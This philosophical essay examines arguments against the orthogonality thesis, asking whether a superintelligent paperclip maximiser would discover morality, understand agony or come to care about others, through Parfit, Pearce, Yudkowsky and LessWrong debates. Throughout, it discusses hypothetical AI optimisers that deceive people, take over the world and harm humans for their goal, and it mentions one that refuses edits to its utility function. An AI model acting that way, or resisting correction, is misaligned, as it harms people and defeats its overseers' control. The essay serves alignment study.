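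Most people would probably agree with Chappell, but greater capability wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose a program schedules operations to minimise patients' pain, but its goal gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays. An operation on Tuesday would cause 10 units of pain, and the same operation on Wednesday, with a better anaesthetic, would cause 1. The program scores Tuesday at −(10 × 0) = 0 and Wednesday at −(1 × 1) = −1, so it chooses Tuesday. A more capable version with the same goal would fit more operations into Tuesdays. The program predicts the pain correctly and never changes how it ranks the two days, so it doesn't have Hortense's internal conflict.

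### From Tuesdays to paperclips

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Parfit's case to machines. It argues that a fully rational being would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, it argues, a mind millions of times smarter than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then pursue pleasure. This argument defends all three premises if very capable systems are rational in general and not just good at getting what they want.

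The essay gives some reasons to expect a highly capable AI to discover moral truths. An AI able to take over the world would have to reason well about almost everything, and it would be odd if ethics were the one subject it couldn't master. It would surely know calculus, and if it can discover mathematical truths, which we don't find by looking at the world, it should be able to discover moral truths too. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but it gave us general powers of reasoning, and we used them to work out that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational.

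A paperclip maximiser has a reason to get its calculus right, because its factories will fail if it doesn't. If it is wrong about whether suffering is bad, or right and unmoved, it makes just as many paperclips. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to discover mathematical truths but not moral ones. It would have to know a great deal of moral philosophy to predict or deceive people, but for this it only needs to know what people believe about suffering, not whether they are right.

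One commenter on the essay compares ethics to geometry. People long assumed that two lines parallel to a third must be parallel to each other, until mathematicians found equally consistent geometries in which they need not be. Likewise, an intelligent being that didn't start by assuming happiness is good might arrive at a consistent set of values that most humans would find repugnant. The essay's author says elsewhere in the discussion that we can grasp some moral truths by reflection, but nobody has shown that every reasoner would grasp the same ones.

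The Tuesday case is also a weak guide to how a paperclip maximiser would respond to suffering. Parfit's man already cares about his own pain on the other six days of the week, so to be rational he only has to drop an arbitrary exception. A paperclip maximiser has no such concern to correct, and Taylor's argument from symmetry had the same problem.

The essay's author isn't certain of the argument either, and puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at nearly 50%. The author thinks moral realism is 85% likely to be true, but raises this to 92.5% by adding half of the remaining 15%. The increase is based on a wager: if realism is false, nothing really matters, so we may as well act as if it is true. Even if this is a good reason for people to act that way, it isn't evidence that realism is true, let alone that a machine would discover moral truths and act on them, so the author's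 estimate for realism should stay at 85%.

### Someone who knows it is wrong and doesn't care

Suppose a professor of ethics sees a man collapse in agony. She believes she ought to call an ambulance and could explain very well why. She has a phone in her hand and nothing else to do, but she feels no inclination to help and walks on. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist.

Motivational externalists think someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without wanting to do it at all. On their account, most people act on their moral judgements because they also want to do what is right. If externalism is true, a paperclip maximiser might discover that suffering is bad and carry on making paperclips. The third premise would then be false, at least as applied to moral reasons, even if moral realism were true.

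Motivational internalists disagree. On the strong version of their view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motive to do it. Nagel similarly thinks that accepting that pain is bad commits a person to wanting it to stop. Dung discusses an argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström that combines strong internalism with moral realism. If there are moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, and nobody can accept a moral truth without being moved, then a superintelligence would have a motive to act morally.

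In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

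Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't make a superintelligence safe, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An internalist who met the professor would deny that she had really judged that she ought to call an ambulance, and might say that by "ought" she only meant what other people call a duty. But this changes only how we describe her, and the man is still lying in the street. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement.

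The argument from reason therefore has a problem with the word "discover". If discovering that suffering is bad includes being moved by it, the third premise holds, but we can no longer assume that a very capable agent would make the discovery. It might predict everything an ethicist would write without making any moral judgements of its own. If discovering that suffering is bad only means being able to give the right answers, a capable agent probably would discover it, but might not care.

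Weaker versions of internalism have a similar difficulty. Some internalists say that a moral judgement moves a person only if she is psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine needn't be psychologically normal. If "practically rational" means disposed to act on the reasons one recognises, the third premise is true by definition, but an agent can be skilled at making paperclips without being rational in this sense.

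An opponent of the orthogonality thesis could instead argue that capability and moral concern tend to develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may have a common root. If so, removing an AI's sensitivity to ethics might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems. Dung replies, as he did to Müller and Cannon, that an agent can have moral ability without having a moral goal. This reply is convincing if responding to suffering only means recognising when it matters morally. If it also means giving suffering weight in one's choices, Railton's hypothesis would support the conclusion that capable agents tend to care, but testing the hypothesis would require studying how such agents learn.

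### Goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen gives a different argument, which doesn't require the agent to discover a moral fact. He starts with how hard it is to define a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left alive who could use it. Designers can't settle every such question in advance, so he thinks the agent will have to learn what its final goal is.

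Petersen argues that an agent can correct its own goal by looking for the version of a vague goal that coheres best with its beliefs and its other aims. This is his reply to the objection that if the agent corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. He compares the agent to Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and company over money and seems to have learned something about what he really wants.

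He points to a design that Bostrom discusses, in which an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one and takes a weighted average:

U(*s*) = Σ P(U*ᵢ* is right | *s*) × U*ᵢ*(*s*)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that every paperclip it makes counts towards its goal, and a 30% chance that only paperclips someone could use count. Plan A makes 1,000 paperclips and leaves nobody alive to use them. Plan B makes 800 and leaves everyone unharmed. Plan A has an expected value of 700 paperclips (0.7 × 1,000), while plan B is worth 800 on either view, so the agent chooses B. It would choose A if it became more than 80% sure that every paperclip counted. So far, the agent spares people only because usable paperclips require people to use them.

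Petersen then tries to get from here to ethics. An agent has to plan with its future selves in mind, and because software can be copied and altered, there will be no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that take over its goal. He thinks the same holds looking backwards. The agent got its goal from its designers, so it should try to understand what they wanted, and they got their goals from other people. The agent will end up looking for a goal that best fits everyone's goals together, and Petersen thinks this search is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

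The agent probably wouldn't go that far. It could treat its designers' wishes as evidence of what "paperclip" means without making those wishes its own, just as a locksmith may ask what a key is for so that he can cut it properly, without adopting his customer's plans. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness, either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that simply being a consistent agent commits one to morality. Gibbard thought a perfectly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering.

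Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each of his steps plausible, but the argument depends on all of them. Five independent steps that were each 80% likely, for example, would have a 33% chance of all being right. He also allows that the argument may not apply to an agent with a simple goal. If a designer could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the agent would not need to learn what its goal was, and so would have no reason to ask why anyone wanted paperclips.

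## Can a mind fully understand agony and remain indifferent to it?

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce argues that agony moves people to act without any help from moral philosophy, because wanting it to stop is part of the feeling. His example is someone who pulls her hand out of a fire without first working out whether she has a reason to. He expects a mind that grasped everyone's agony as well as its own to respond to all of it in the same way, without having to be persuaded that suffering gives it a reason to care.

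### How Pearce gets from knowing to caring

Pearce holds that minds represent one another more or less well. A complete record of a burned man's nerves captures what Pearce calls the formal properties of the man's mind, but it leaves out what the burn feels like. Pearce supposes that every experience is a physical state with a place and a time, so the feel of a burn is a fact about nature, like the mass of an electron. A mind that can't learn such facts falls short of what he calls representational adequacy, however good it is at physics.

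Pearce doubts that it even makes sense to say "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter". On his view, the awfulness is part of the sensation, rather than a judgement the sufferer then makes about a neutral sensation. A mind that represented all of the sensation would have to represent the awfulness too, and Pearce thinks it could do this only by finding the sensation awful. He would therefore say that a mind that stayed calm had represented something milder than agony.

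We can often represent a quality without having it. The sentence "the soup is hot" isn't hot, and a doctor can write "severe pain" in her notes without feeling any. Pearce would say that these are poor representations of how heat and pain feel. But then a perfect representation of agony seems to be agony itself, and it is unsurprising that a mind in agony is disturbed by it.

The argument so far covers only a mind's response to its own feelings. Pearce extends it to other people's pain by appealing to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which someone who sees a stranger cut his finger may feel a stab of pain in her own. He imagines a mind with a perfect version of this ability. It would feel every creature's pain as its own, and could no more wantonly hurt someone than keep its hand in a fire. He thinks people fall short of this because evolution gave each of us the illusion of being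 at the centre of the world.

Pearce includes this ability in his provisional list of what a full-spectrum superintelligence would need. The list also includes a unified self, the mathematical skill that IQ tests measure, and a way to tell what is important from what is trivial. This last requirement partly builds the argument's conclusion into the definition, because a mind that knew everything about agony but ranked it below paperclips would not count as a full-spectrum superintelligence, whatever else it could do.

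Pearce claims that a mind that passed the test would care about suffering, but this doesn't mean it would want to keep humans as they are. He says it might rebuild our matter into something blissful. In the comments on HedWeb, he says this appears to follow from applying classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, on a cosmic scale. When asked for the odds, he said only that they were greater than one in a million.

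### Powerful minds that feel nothing

Pearce doesn't claim that every powerful optimiser would care about others' suffering. He describes a machine with no experiences that someone might program to fill the world with bliss or misery, and that would do either without any insight into what it was doing. On HedWeb he grants that "narrow" superintelligences could turn both cows and humans into paperclips. In the discussion under a 2019 reprint of his argument, a defender of his view also grants that an AI without feelings could take over the world, but says it could not explore the many kinds of experience that evolution has never used.

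The exception may cover every optimiser that runs on an ordinary computer. Pearce conjectures that the unity of conscious experience depends on quantum effects in the brain, and that ordinary digital computers will therefore never be more than trivially conscious. He admits this isn't a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that large-scale quantum effects of the kind Pearce's conjecture requires would vanish within 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain. But if Pearce is right, no ordinary digital computer could have the understanding that he expects to lead to care. He says on HedWeb that his hopeful prediction is more credible if superintelligences turn out to be our descendants, who have edited their genes to become more intelligent.

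Pearce thinks a machine without feelings would have a weakness. To outwit people, it would have to predict what they do, and calculating the movements of all their atoms would take longer than the age of the universe. It could predict some behaviour from habit, since nobody needs a theory of mind to guess that Fred will take his usual walk to the bus stop. But people also talk about their experiences and act on them, and some spend their lives studying consciousness. Pearce asks how a machine that had never experienced anything would interpret this behaviour.

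Pearce says that this argument isn't decisive, and that it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether machines will match human mind-reading. One can predict a person in many ways without tracking their atoms or sharing their feelings. Since Pearce wrote in 2012, language models have learned from text alone to predict much of what people say about pain, and nobody has shown that they had to feel pain to do it.

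### Predicting pain without having it

Yudkowsky's main reply to Pearce in 2013 was that one mind can model another without being built like it. Yudkowsky isn't built like a paperclip maximiser, but he can work out what one would do. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser could work out how much Pearce wants to be happy and why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe. It could predict everything he does without being happy or feeling any sympathy for him.

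This reply relies on the view that learning more about the world means ruling out more of the ways it could be. Suppose an optimiser thinks that a patient's brain could be in any of 1,000 states, and tests rule out 999 of them. If the state of his brain fixes what he feels, the optimiser has nothing left to rule out, even by feeling pain itself. If it doesn't, there is something more to know, but it would make no difference to what the patient did, provided that physics alone determines how bodies move.

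Pearce accepts that proviso. He writes that, to the best of our knowledge, physics is causally closed and complete, and its equations describe all the behaviour of matter. He also accepts that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate any process that can be put into digital form. So his doubts about predictors without feelings must concern what real machines could calculate in time, which is an engineering question whose answer could differ between designs.

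Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. He argued that when something makes us happy, our brains make us want to pursue it, but we can't observe how they do this, so happiness itself seems desirable to anyone. When we imagine another mind that knows all about happiness, we use our own brains to do it, so the mind we imagine wants it too. Yudkowsky said he had once held a view like Pearce's and rejected it in 2003.

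Pearce answered that happiness and motivation can occur separately. Heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, and he thought that combining a drug that knocks out the brain's dopamine system with one that stimulates its opioid "hotspots" could do the same. Someone in the thread replied that the thought of the bliss still makes people want the drug again, and that a being with no desires at all might not be capable of happiness.

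Pearce's example is a problem for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky means that happiness is only an instruction to act. It is also a problem for Pearce, because if someone can be in bliss without being drawn towards anything, perhaps someone could be in agony without being driven to stop it. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. Some philosophers would say that he isn't in pain. If he is, a mind could feel pain fully without being moved by it, and Pearce would need another reason to think that understanding agony changes what a mind does.

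### Understanding a paperclip lover

Pearce told Yudkowsky that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. One commenter replied that, similarly, anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their ineffable appeal.

There is a serious objection to defining full understanding as feeling what another mind feels and being moved as it is moved. On that definition, anyone who fully understood a sadist would want to hurt people, and anyone who fully understood a creature that finds paperclips as overwhelmingly wonderful as people find agony awful would start making paperclips. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the word "know". If an unfeeling paperclip maximiser doesn't know what happiness is because happiness doesn't compel it, then Pearce can't know what it is like to be a paperclip maximiser that has feelings, because he isn't compelled to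 make paperclips.

Other commenters pointed out that the standard paperclip maximiser has no feelings about paperclips for anyone to share. The objection therefore requires a creature that has such feelings, and one commenter suggested that obsessive-compulsive disorder makes such a creature more plausible.

In a comment on HedWeb, Pearce describes how scientists could turn a man into a paperclip fanatic using conditioning, indoctrination and electrodes in the brain's reward centres. If they then gave him drugs to block dopamine and opioids, he would look at a paperclip and feel nothing. He would realise that paperclips had seemed valuable only because his brain had linked them to pleasure. Agony isn't about any object in this way, so Pearce thinks that nobody could stop minding it by making a similar discovery.

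This difference seems real. Morphine can also stop agony, but Pearce could say that it removes the experience, whereas the blocking drugs leave the fanatic's idea of a paperclip intact and remove only its appeal. But learning what causes a feeling doesn't always weaken it. A father who reads that his love for his daughter depends on hormones goes on loving her, and he wouldn't take a drug to stop. The fanatic might refuse the blocking drugs too, since he would make fewer paperclips after taking them.

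More generally, Pearce doubts that there could be any value without valence. "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" he asks. If he is right, pleasure and pain are the only scale of value, so a love of paperclips could not be a rival to it. He allows that if there were a separate feeling of "clippiness", humans would be ignorant of it, and the remedy would be to add something to our brains that let us feel it. When he tries to say how a mind with both scales would choose between them, he admits he is floundering.

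An optimiser can pursue a goal without anything mattering to it, just as a thermostat can turn on the heating without minding the cold. So even if nothing matters to a being without valence, which may well be true, that doesn't rule out an unfeeling paperclip maximiser. To rule it out, Pearce would have to show that nothing can pursue a goal very capably without feeling something, and his concession about narrow superintelligences suggests that he doesn't believe this.

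A commenter called CCC raised the question of how much weight an agent gives to pain. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can feel pleasure and pain but values paperclips a million times more. If an hour of agony counts as a loss of one millionth of a paperclip, 5,000 hours count as a loss of 0.005 paperclips, so the agent would go on making paperclips while in terrible pain. Pearce replied to similar suggestions that a maximiser consumed by unbearable agony would stop making paperclips. That is plausible for a human or a mouse, because severe pain can interrupt whatever else their brains are doing. Whether it would do the same in an artificial mind might depend on the design.

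CCC also doubted that pain feels the same to everyone, citing the needle at a blood donation clinic, which hurts a little but isn't at all disturbing. Pearce agreed that people vary, but said that nobody relishes being waterboarded, and that masochists enjoy pain only because it releases the body's own opioids, so a drug that blocks opioids would stop them enjoying it. CCC answered that an experience can be unwelcome to everyone without feeling the same to everyone. Pearce's argument may only need extreme pain to be always unwelcome, which is probably true among humans and other animals. But these creatures all inherited their nervous systems from common ancestors, so they are weak evidence about minds with a different design.

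### A sufferer inside the agent

A commenter called Kawoomba thought that a good enough paperclip maximiser would end up in pain whether or not its designers intended it. To predict people almost perfectly, it could run an internal model that works just as a suffering person does. If anything that works that way suffers, then the model suffers. We say that a man is in pain even though only part of his brain produces the pain, so we should say the same of the paperclip maximiser.

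One reply was that a model can give the right answers without going through the process it models. The mathematician Reuben Goodstein described a procedure that starts from any positive whole number and usually makes it enormous before bringing it down to zero. This can take longer than the age of the universe, but it always ends at zero, so a program that prints "0" gives the same final answer without running the procedure. Similarly, a model of a patient might predict her screams without containing anything that hurts. Even on this view, a paperclip maximiser could cause agony just by thinking about people in agony, because it would have no reason to avoid running models that suffer and quite likely would run them.

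Even then, the maximiser might not care. Suppose it wants to know whether a plan that burns people will make them fight back, so it runs a model of a burn victim. The simulated victim begs for the pain to stop. The part of the agent that chooses plans receives only one number from the model, a 3% chance of resistance, and uses it to calculate the expected number of paperclips. The agony is real and occurs inside the agent, but it affects the agent's choice only through that number. Kawoomba had already granted that the feelings wouldn't guide the agent's actions. Another commenter compared the agent to a rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, since the words don't make the rock swerve to avoid hitting someone.

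Someone building a paperclip maximiser might deliberately design it to understand agony and remain indifferent. One commenter said he would keep the parts that model people separate from the part that holds the goal, so that nothing the modelled people felt could change the goal. He thought a perfect model of another being might affect the values of whoever ran it, but he saw no reason why it had to and would consider it a design fault if it did.

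Pearce could reply that to understand suffering in his sense, a full-spectrum superintelligence must be a unified subject that experiences the other's point of view as though it were its own. An agent with a sufferer sealed in a separate compartment wouldn't know what pain is like, just as a hospital doesn't know merely by having patients in it. This is a good answer to Kawoomba, but the agent still has everything it needs to make paperclips, because its 3% estimate is accurate. Letting the victim's agony spread through the rest of its mind wouldn't improve the estimate, and the agent might make fewer paperclips.

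Sharing the pain might not lead the agent to help anyone, either. Like the friend who could feel better by leaving the ward, an agent that wanted only to end its own distress could switch off its model of the victim and leave the real victim to suffer. Pearce expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to care about the victim's pain as well as its own copy of that pain, because it would see no important difference between the two. But this is a claim about how the superintelligence would reason about itself and others, and it doesn't follow from what agony feels like.

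### What Mary learns

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns everything that physics and biology can tell her about colour, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson argued that only then does she learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that there must be non-physical facts, although he later changed his mind.

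Pearce has a similar story about a tribe of people blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he becomes convinced that they are profoundly important. He can't persuade the others. They are excellent reasoners, but they have nothing to compare his experiences with, so he sounds mad to them. Pearce thinks a machine without feelings would be in the same position about agony, and that it would have to feel something to understand, because no argument would be enough.

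Suppose Mary has never felt pain and has learned everything science can teach about burns. One day she touches a hot stove. She pulls her hand away and thinks, "So that's what it's like." Philosophers disagree about what she has gained.

If Mary has learned a new fact, then a mind that has never felt a burn is ignorant of something, as Pearce says. He compares ignorance of agony with ignorance of the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Someone building such a machine would stop if he grasped the law, because he would see that the machine couldn't work. A paperclip factory works just as well whether or not its owner knows what a burn is like. The commenter wedrifid suggested comparing the paperclip maximiser to a microchip engineer who has never studied cubism. She could learn about it if someone paid her to, but it wouldn't help her design chips. A new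 fact about burns could improve the P in the optimiser's formula, but it wouldn't change V without some further mechanism linking the two.

Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains abilities when she first sees a red tomato, and doesn't learn any fact. She can now remember, imagine and recognise red, just as someone who learns to ride a bicycle can do something that no book could have taught her. If Lewis is right, an optimiser that has never felt pain lacks an ability but isn't missing any facts, and whether it needs that ability depends on what it is trying to do. People who can imagine pain also don't always do so. After touching a hot stove, Mary can imagine what a burned stranger is going through, but she can also think about something else.

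On another view, Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, which is more than gaining an ability. She is like someone who has read all about a city and then visits it. She already knew everything about the brain state that people call a burning pain, and now she knows it by being in it. This view fits Pearce's assumption that experiences are physical states, but it weakens his charge of ignorance, because a complete physical description of the burned man would already include his pain. Pearce could answer that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that Mary's books therefore left out experience, which is what some matter is like in itself.

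Whichever of these accounts is right, Mary's pain moves her mainly while her hand is on the stove. An hour later she knows what a burn is like, but nothing makes her pull a stranger's hand off a stove unless she also cares about the stranger. Pearce would say that her memory is a faint copy and she no longer fully understands. But if only someone currently in agony fully understands it, then most doctors don't fully understand agony, nor do most people who have been through it.

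### What Pearce would have to show

Pearce's argument has a problem with the word "understand", much like the one the argument from reason has with "discover". If fully understanding agony includes being moved by it, then by definition nobody can fully understand it and remain indifferent. But we can't assume that a very capable optimiser would understand agony in this sense, because it might predict people perfectly without doing so.

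If understanding agony means something that doesn't include being moved, such as predicting it, remembering it, being able to imagine it or running a model that feels it, then a capable optimiser might well have some of these, but it could have any of them and still be indifferent. For example, a torturer who once broke his own leg can know roughly what his prisoner is feeling and continue to hurt him.

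To escape this dilemma, Pearce would first have to describe full understanding without mentioning caring, perhaps as "experiencing another's agony as part of one's own unified mind". He would then have to show that any mind in this state gives weight to the other creature's suffering, even a mind that is built very differently from an animal's and could easily end its own distress by other means. That would mean showing that Lewis's madman is impossible, or at least impossible to build.

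He would also have to show that an optimiser can't become extremely capable without this kind of understanding. It would help his case if machines without feelings eventually stopped getting better at predicting people, and only machines with feelings could go further. This would be hard to test, because nobody yet knows how to tell which machines have feelings. And for some tasks, sharing another's agony would make a mind less capable. A surgeon operating without anaesthetic on a battlefield has to know how much she is hurting her patient, but if she felt every cut as he does, she couldn't hold the knife steady.

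## Would an agent with its own pleasure and pain care about anyone else's?

A paperclip maximiser that has never felt anything has no dislike of pain to extend to other creatures. An optimiser with its own pleasure and pain might have such a dislike. If it avoided agony because agony is awful, it might see that other creatures' agony is awful too, and try to prevent it. Whether it would do so depends first on whether and how its feelings affect its choices.

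### Three machines that feel heat

Suppose a machine runs a factory and feels pain when it overheats. It can cool itself by dumping scalding water into a stream where people wash. It knows they are there, and because heat hurts it too, it has some idea of what a scald feels like.

One version of this machine chooses whichever plan produces the most goods. Its pain is real but plays no part in the choice, so feeling pain doesn't make it look after even itself. It will run hot for a year if that raises output.

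Another version chooses whichever plan leaves it feeling best. It dumps the water as soon as the heat hurts, unless it expects the bathers to retaliate by cutting off its power.

The last version counts the bathers' feelings along with its own. It ranks outcomes like this:

V(*o*) = own feelings in *o* + *w* × others' feelings in *o*

The weight *w* is the strength of the coupling. If *w* is 0, the machine cares only about its own feelings, if *w* is 1, it counts everyone's feelings equally, and if *w* is negative, it takes pleasure in others' pain.

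Few people doubt that feelings can steer an agent, or that a designer could give a machine a positive *w*. The dispute is about whether having feelings of its own would lead a machine to raise *w* from 0. Under the formula, it has no reason to, because its own pain enters the first term and does not change *w*.

### What a wider hedonic range changes

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a mind that could suffer more than we can might not take suffering more seriously than we do.

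Suppose dumping the water brings the machine 1 unit of relief and causes the bathers 5 units of pain. The machine refrains if its own gain is less than *w* times their loss. If *w* is 0.5, their loss counts as 2.5, which is more than the machine's gain of 1, so it refrains.

Now suppose the machine's hedonic range becomes ten times as wide. Overheating hurts it ten times as much, so the relief is worth 10. If it still counts the bathers' loss as 2.5, it dumps the water. Being able to suffer more has made it more dangerous, because it gains more from dumping the water.

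But the machine might also read the bathers' pain on its own wider scale and take their loss to be 50. With *w* at 0.5, this counts as 25, which is more than 10, so the machine refrains again. It refrains whenever *w* is above 0.2 (10 ÷ 50), the same threshold as before its range widened (1 ÷ 5), because both amounts grew tenfold. If *w* is 0, the bathers' loss counts as nothing on any scale, so no hedonic range would make the machine refrain.

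It is hard to say which scale is right. Pearce suggests on HedWeb that we can measure how intense an animal's pain is by how hard the animal will work to avoid it. This is a reasonable way to compare two pains in the same animal. To compare a bather with a machine, we would also have to assume that the same effort is equally burdensome to both.

Even an impartial machine, with *w* at 1, will dump the water and scald the bathers if its relief really is worth 10 and their loss 5. Pearce accepts this consequence. He told Yudkowsky that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence superhuman anguish, it would be entitled to put that anguish before mere human despair, because its hedonic range was wider than ours. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised the same problem in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of everything than we do that, under utilitarianism,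 we ought to let it have everything.

### Jane, Jill and the cow

Pearce argues that an ideally rational agent would not have a *w* of 0. He joined the argument on LessWrong by objecting to an example in the *Decision Theory FAQ*, which was about what an agent with perfect rationality and infinite computing power would choose. In the example, a woman called Jane chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational, because a veggie burger would have been almost as nice and the cow's preference not to have its throat slit was much stronger than her preference for beef.

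He contrasts Jane with Jill, who weighs other creatures' preferences as well as her own, including preferences she can't feel. Jill puts a cow before a mosquito because the cow is more sentient, and she can ignore creatures so far away that nothing she does will ever affect them. But she never favours a weak preference over a strong one just because the weak one is hers.

Pearce thinks Jane favours herself because of an egocentric illusion. Each of us sees a world centred on our own body, so our own wants seem to matter more than anyone else's. Natural selection favoured animals that saw things this way. It also made us favour our relatives. A woman shares about half of her genes with a brother and an eighth with a cousin, so her genes do as well if she dies to save two brothers or eight cousins as if she lets them die. Pearce thinks none of this shows whose feelings matter. He compares a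 theory of rational choice that favours the chooser to a theory of physics that puts the earth at the centre of the universe.

Pearce also imagines Jane and Jill as slave owners. Both want a comfortable life, and neither believes in objective moral truths. Both know that their slaves want freedom more than they want comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because she feels her own preference and only knows about theirs.

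Jill could also spend her savings now and be destitute in old age. She can't feel the hunger she would have at eighty, any more than she can feel a slave's longing to be free. Most people would still call it irrational to ignore that hunger. Pearce concludes that being unable to feel a preference is no excuse for ignoring it, whoever has it. The comparison doesn't depend on moral realism, so it avoids some of the difficulties of the argument from reason.

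It does rule out one excuse, but Jane can still argue that she will become the pensioner and not the slave. A commenter called Khafra pointed out that a preference can't affect an agent's plans unless some mechanism connects the two. In humans, natural selection produced such a mechanism, which is why we care about our relatives and, to some extent, strangers.

### Whether Jane has made a mistake

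Jane suffers from an illusion only if she believes something false, and one commenter denied that she does. On the commenter's account, Jane doesn't think she is special. She models the world accurately and works out which plan will get Jane the most burgers. Pearce grants that the egocentric bias is absurd when spelled out, but thinks the way we treat other creatures shows we have it.

Our behaviour alone can't show this, because an agent with a *w* of 0 would behave the same way with or without illusions. A football fan can want her team to win without believing that it deserves to. If Jane did believe that the world revolved around her, losing that belief would improve her predictions, which she could then use to get more burgers. A correct view of the self improves P but may leave V unchanged.

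Pearce himself says accurate and impartial knowledge of others' feelings would have put our ancestors at a disadvantage, and that psychopaths can often predict people better than those people can themselves. So an agent that favours itself needn't be worse at getting what it wants. Khafra thought competition would even weed out agents that gave weight to creatures unable to reproduce or make contracts. He allowed that a plantation owner who tried to satisfy everyone on the plantation might end up happier, but only because humans already care about one another.

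Another commenter, Kyre, invented a character called Cow Satan to test Pearce's claim. Cow Satan has studied slaughter for centuries and has virtually experienced being slaughtered. He understands better than any cow why cows don't want to die, but he gives those reasons no weight. Pearce replied that the idea contains a hidden contradiction, and appealed again to mirror-touch synaesthesia.

Suppose a burger gives Jane 1 unit of pleasure and slaughter causes the cow 100 units of pain. If Jane feels all 100 units herself, she will spare the cow even with a *w* of 0, because the pain is now in the first term of her formula. But she is protecting herself, not correcting an illusion about her own importance. She would order the burger if she could take a pill that blocked the cow's pain from reaching her.

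One commenter in the thread, notsonewuser, had feelings of his own but didn't want a higher *w*. He said he had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it, partly because he knew they were suffering. He said that no fact would change his mind, and that rewiring his brain could make him feel empathy for ants but he didn't want that. Pearce replied that notsonewuser was misrepresenting what the ants felt, but admitted that he probably couldn't change notsonewuser's mind without the rewiring. Like the paperclip maximiser that refuses an edit to its utility function, notsonewuser judged the change by the preferences he already had.

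### If there are no separate selves

Jane's excuse for providing for her old age while keeping slaves was that she would be the pensioner. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives a reason to doubt that this matters so much. Suppose surgeons divide a woman's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with her memories and character. They can't both be her, because there are two of them. But if only one half had survived, we would have said she had survived, and it would be strange if she died because the other half survived too. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which can be stronger or weaker. Jane at thirty may be only weakly connected in this way to Jane at eighty.

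Some people take more radical views. According to empty individualism, a subject of experience lasts only a moment, so the pensioner is no more Jane than the slave is. According to open individualism, everybody is the same subject, so the slave is Jane too. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce asks whether posthumans will share our naive ideas about identity, and his comments elsewhere suggest he expects they won't.

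*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2013 essay by a LessWrong user called Jonatas, uses such views to argue that any superintelligence would care about everyone's feelings. A commenter called Carl restated the argument in steps, and Jonatas accepted his version with a small change of wording:

1. An intelligent being with feelings works out that good and bad feelings are all that it really values.
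2. This makes it an egoist, which wants good feelings for itself.
3. It then realises that there are no separate selves, so there is no "itself" to favour.
4. It is left wanting good feelings wherever they occur.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. If Jane comes to believe that the pensioner and the slave are equally distant from her, she can treat them alike by caring about both or by neglecting both. Parfit thinks one can reasonably accept or reject the claim that, if he is right about identity, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. A machine that accepted this claim might stop planning for its own comfort without starting to plan for anyone else's.

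Open individualism seems more promising, because if Jane and the slave are the same subject, her self-interest already covers the slave. But a goal need not refer to a self. A designer could make the factory machine minimise pain in one particular set of circuits. The machine could agree that a single subject feels both its own heat and the bathers' scalds, and still dump the water. One commenter on the essay asked which part of the program would fail if someone built a robot that simply used its own viewpoint. Jonatas conceded that people could build such a robot, but said it wouldn't have general superintelligence because making paperclips is a philosophically stupid goal. That reply assumes its conclusion by defining superintelligence to exclude such goals.

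Another commenter agreed that there is no logical basis for favouring one's own viewpoint, but said there is none for *not* favouring it either, and that most organisms are made to favour it. Someone answered that we shouldn't believe we are more important than others when we have no evidence for it. That is true of beliefs, but the orthogonality thesis is about whether it is also true of desires, so neither side can assume its own answer. But Jonatas was predicting what a superintelligence would do, so he needs some process that would change its desires once its beliefs were right.

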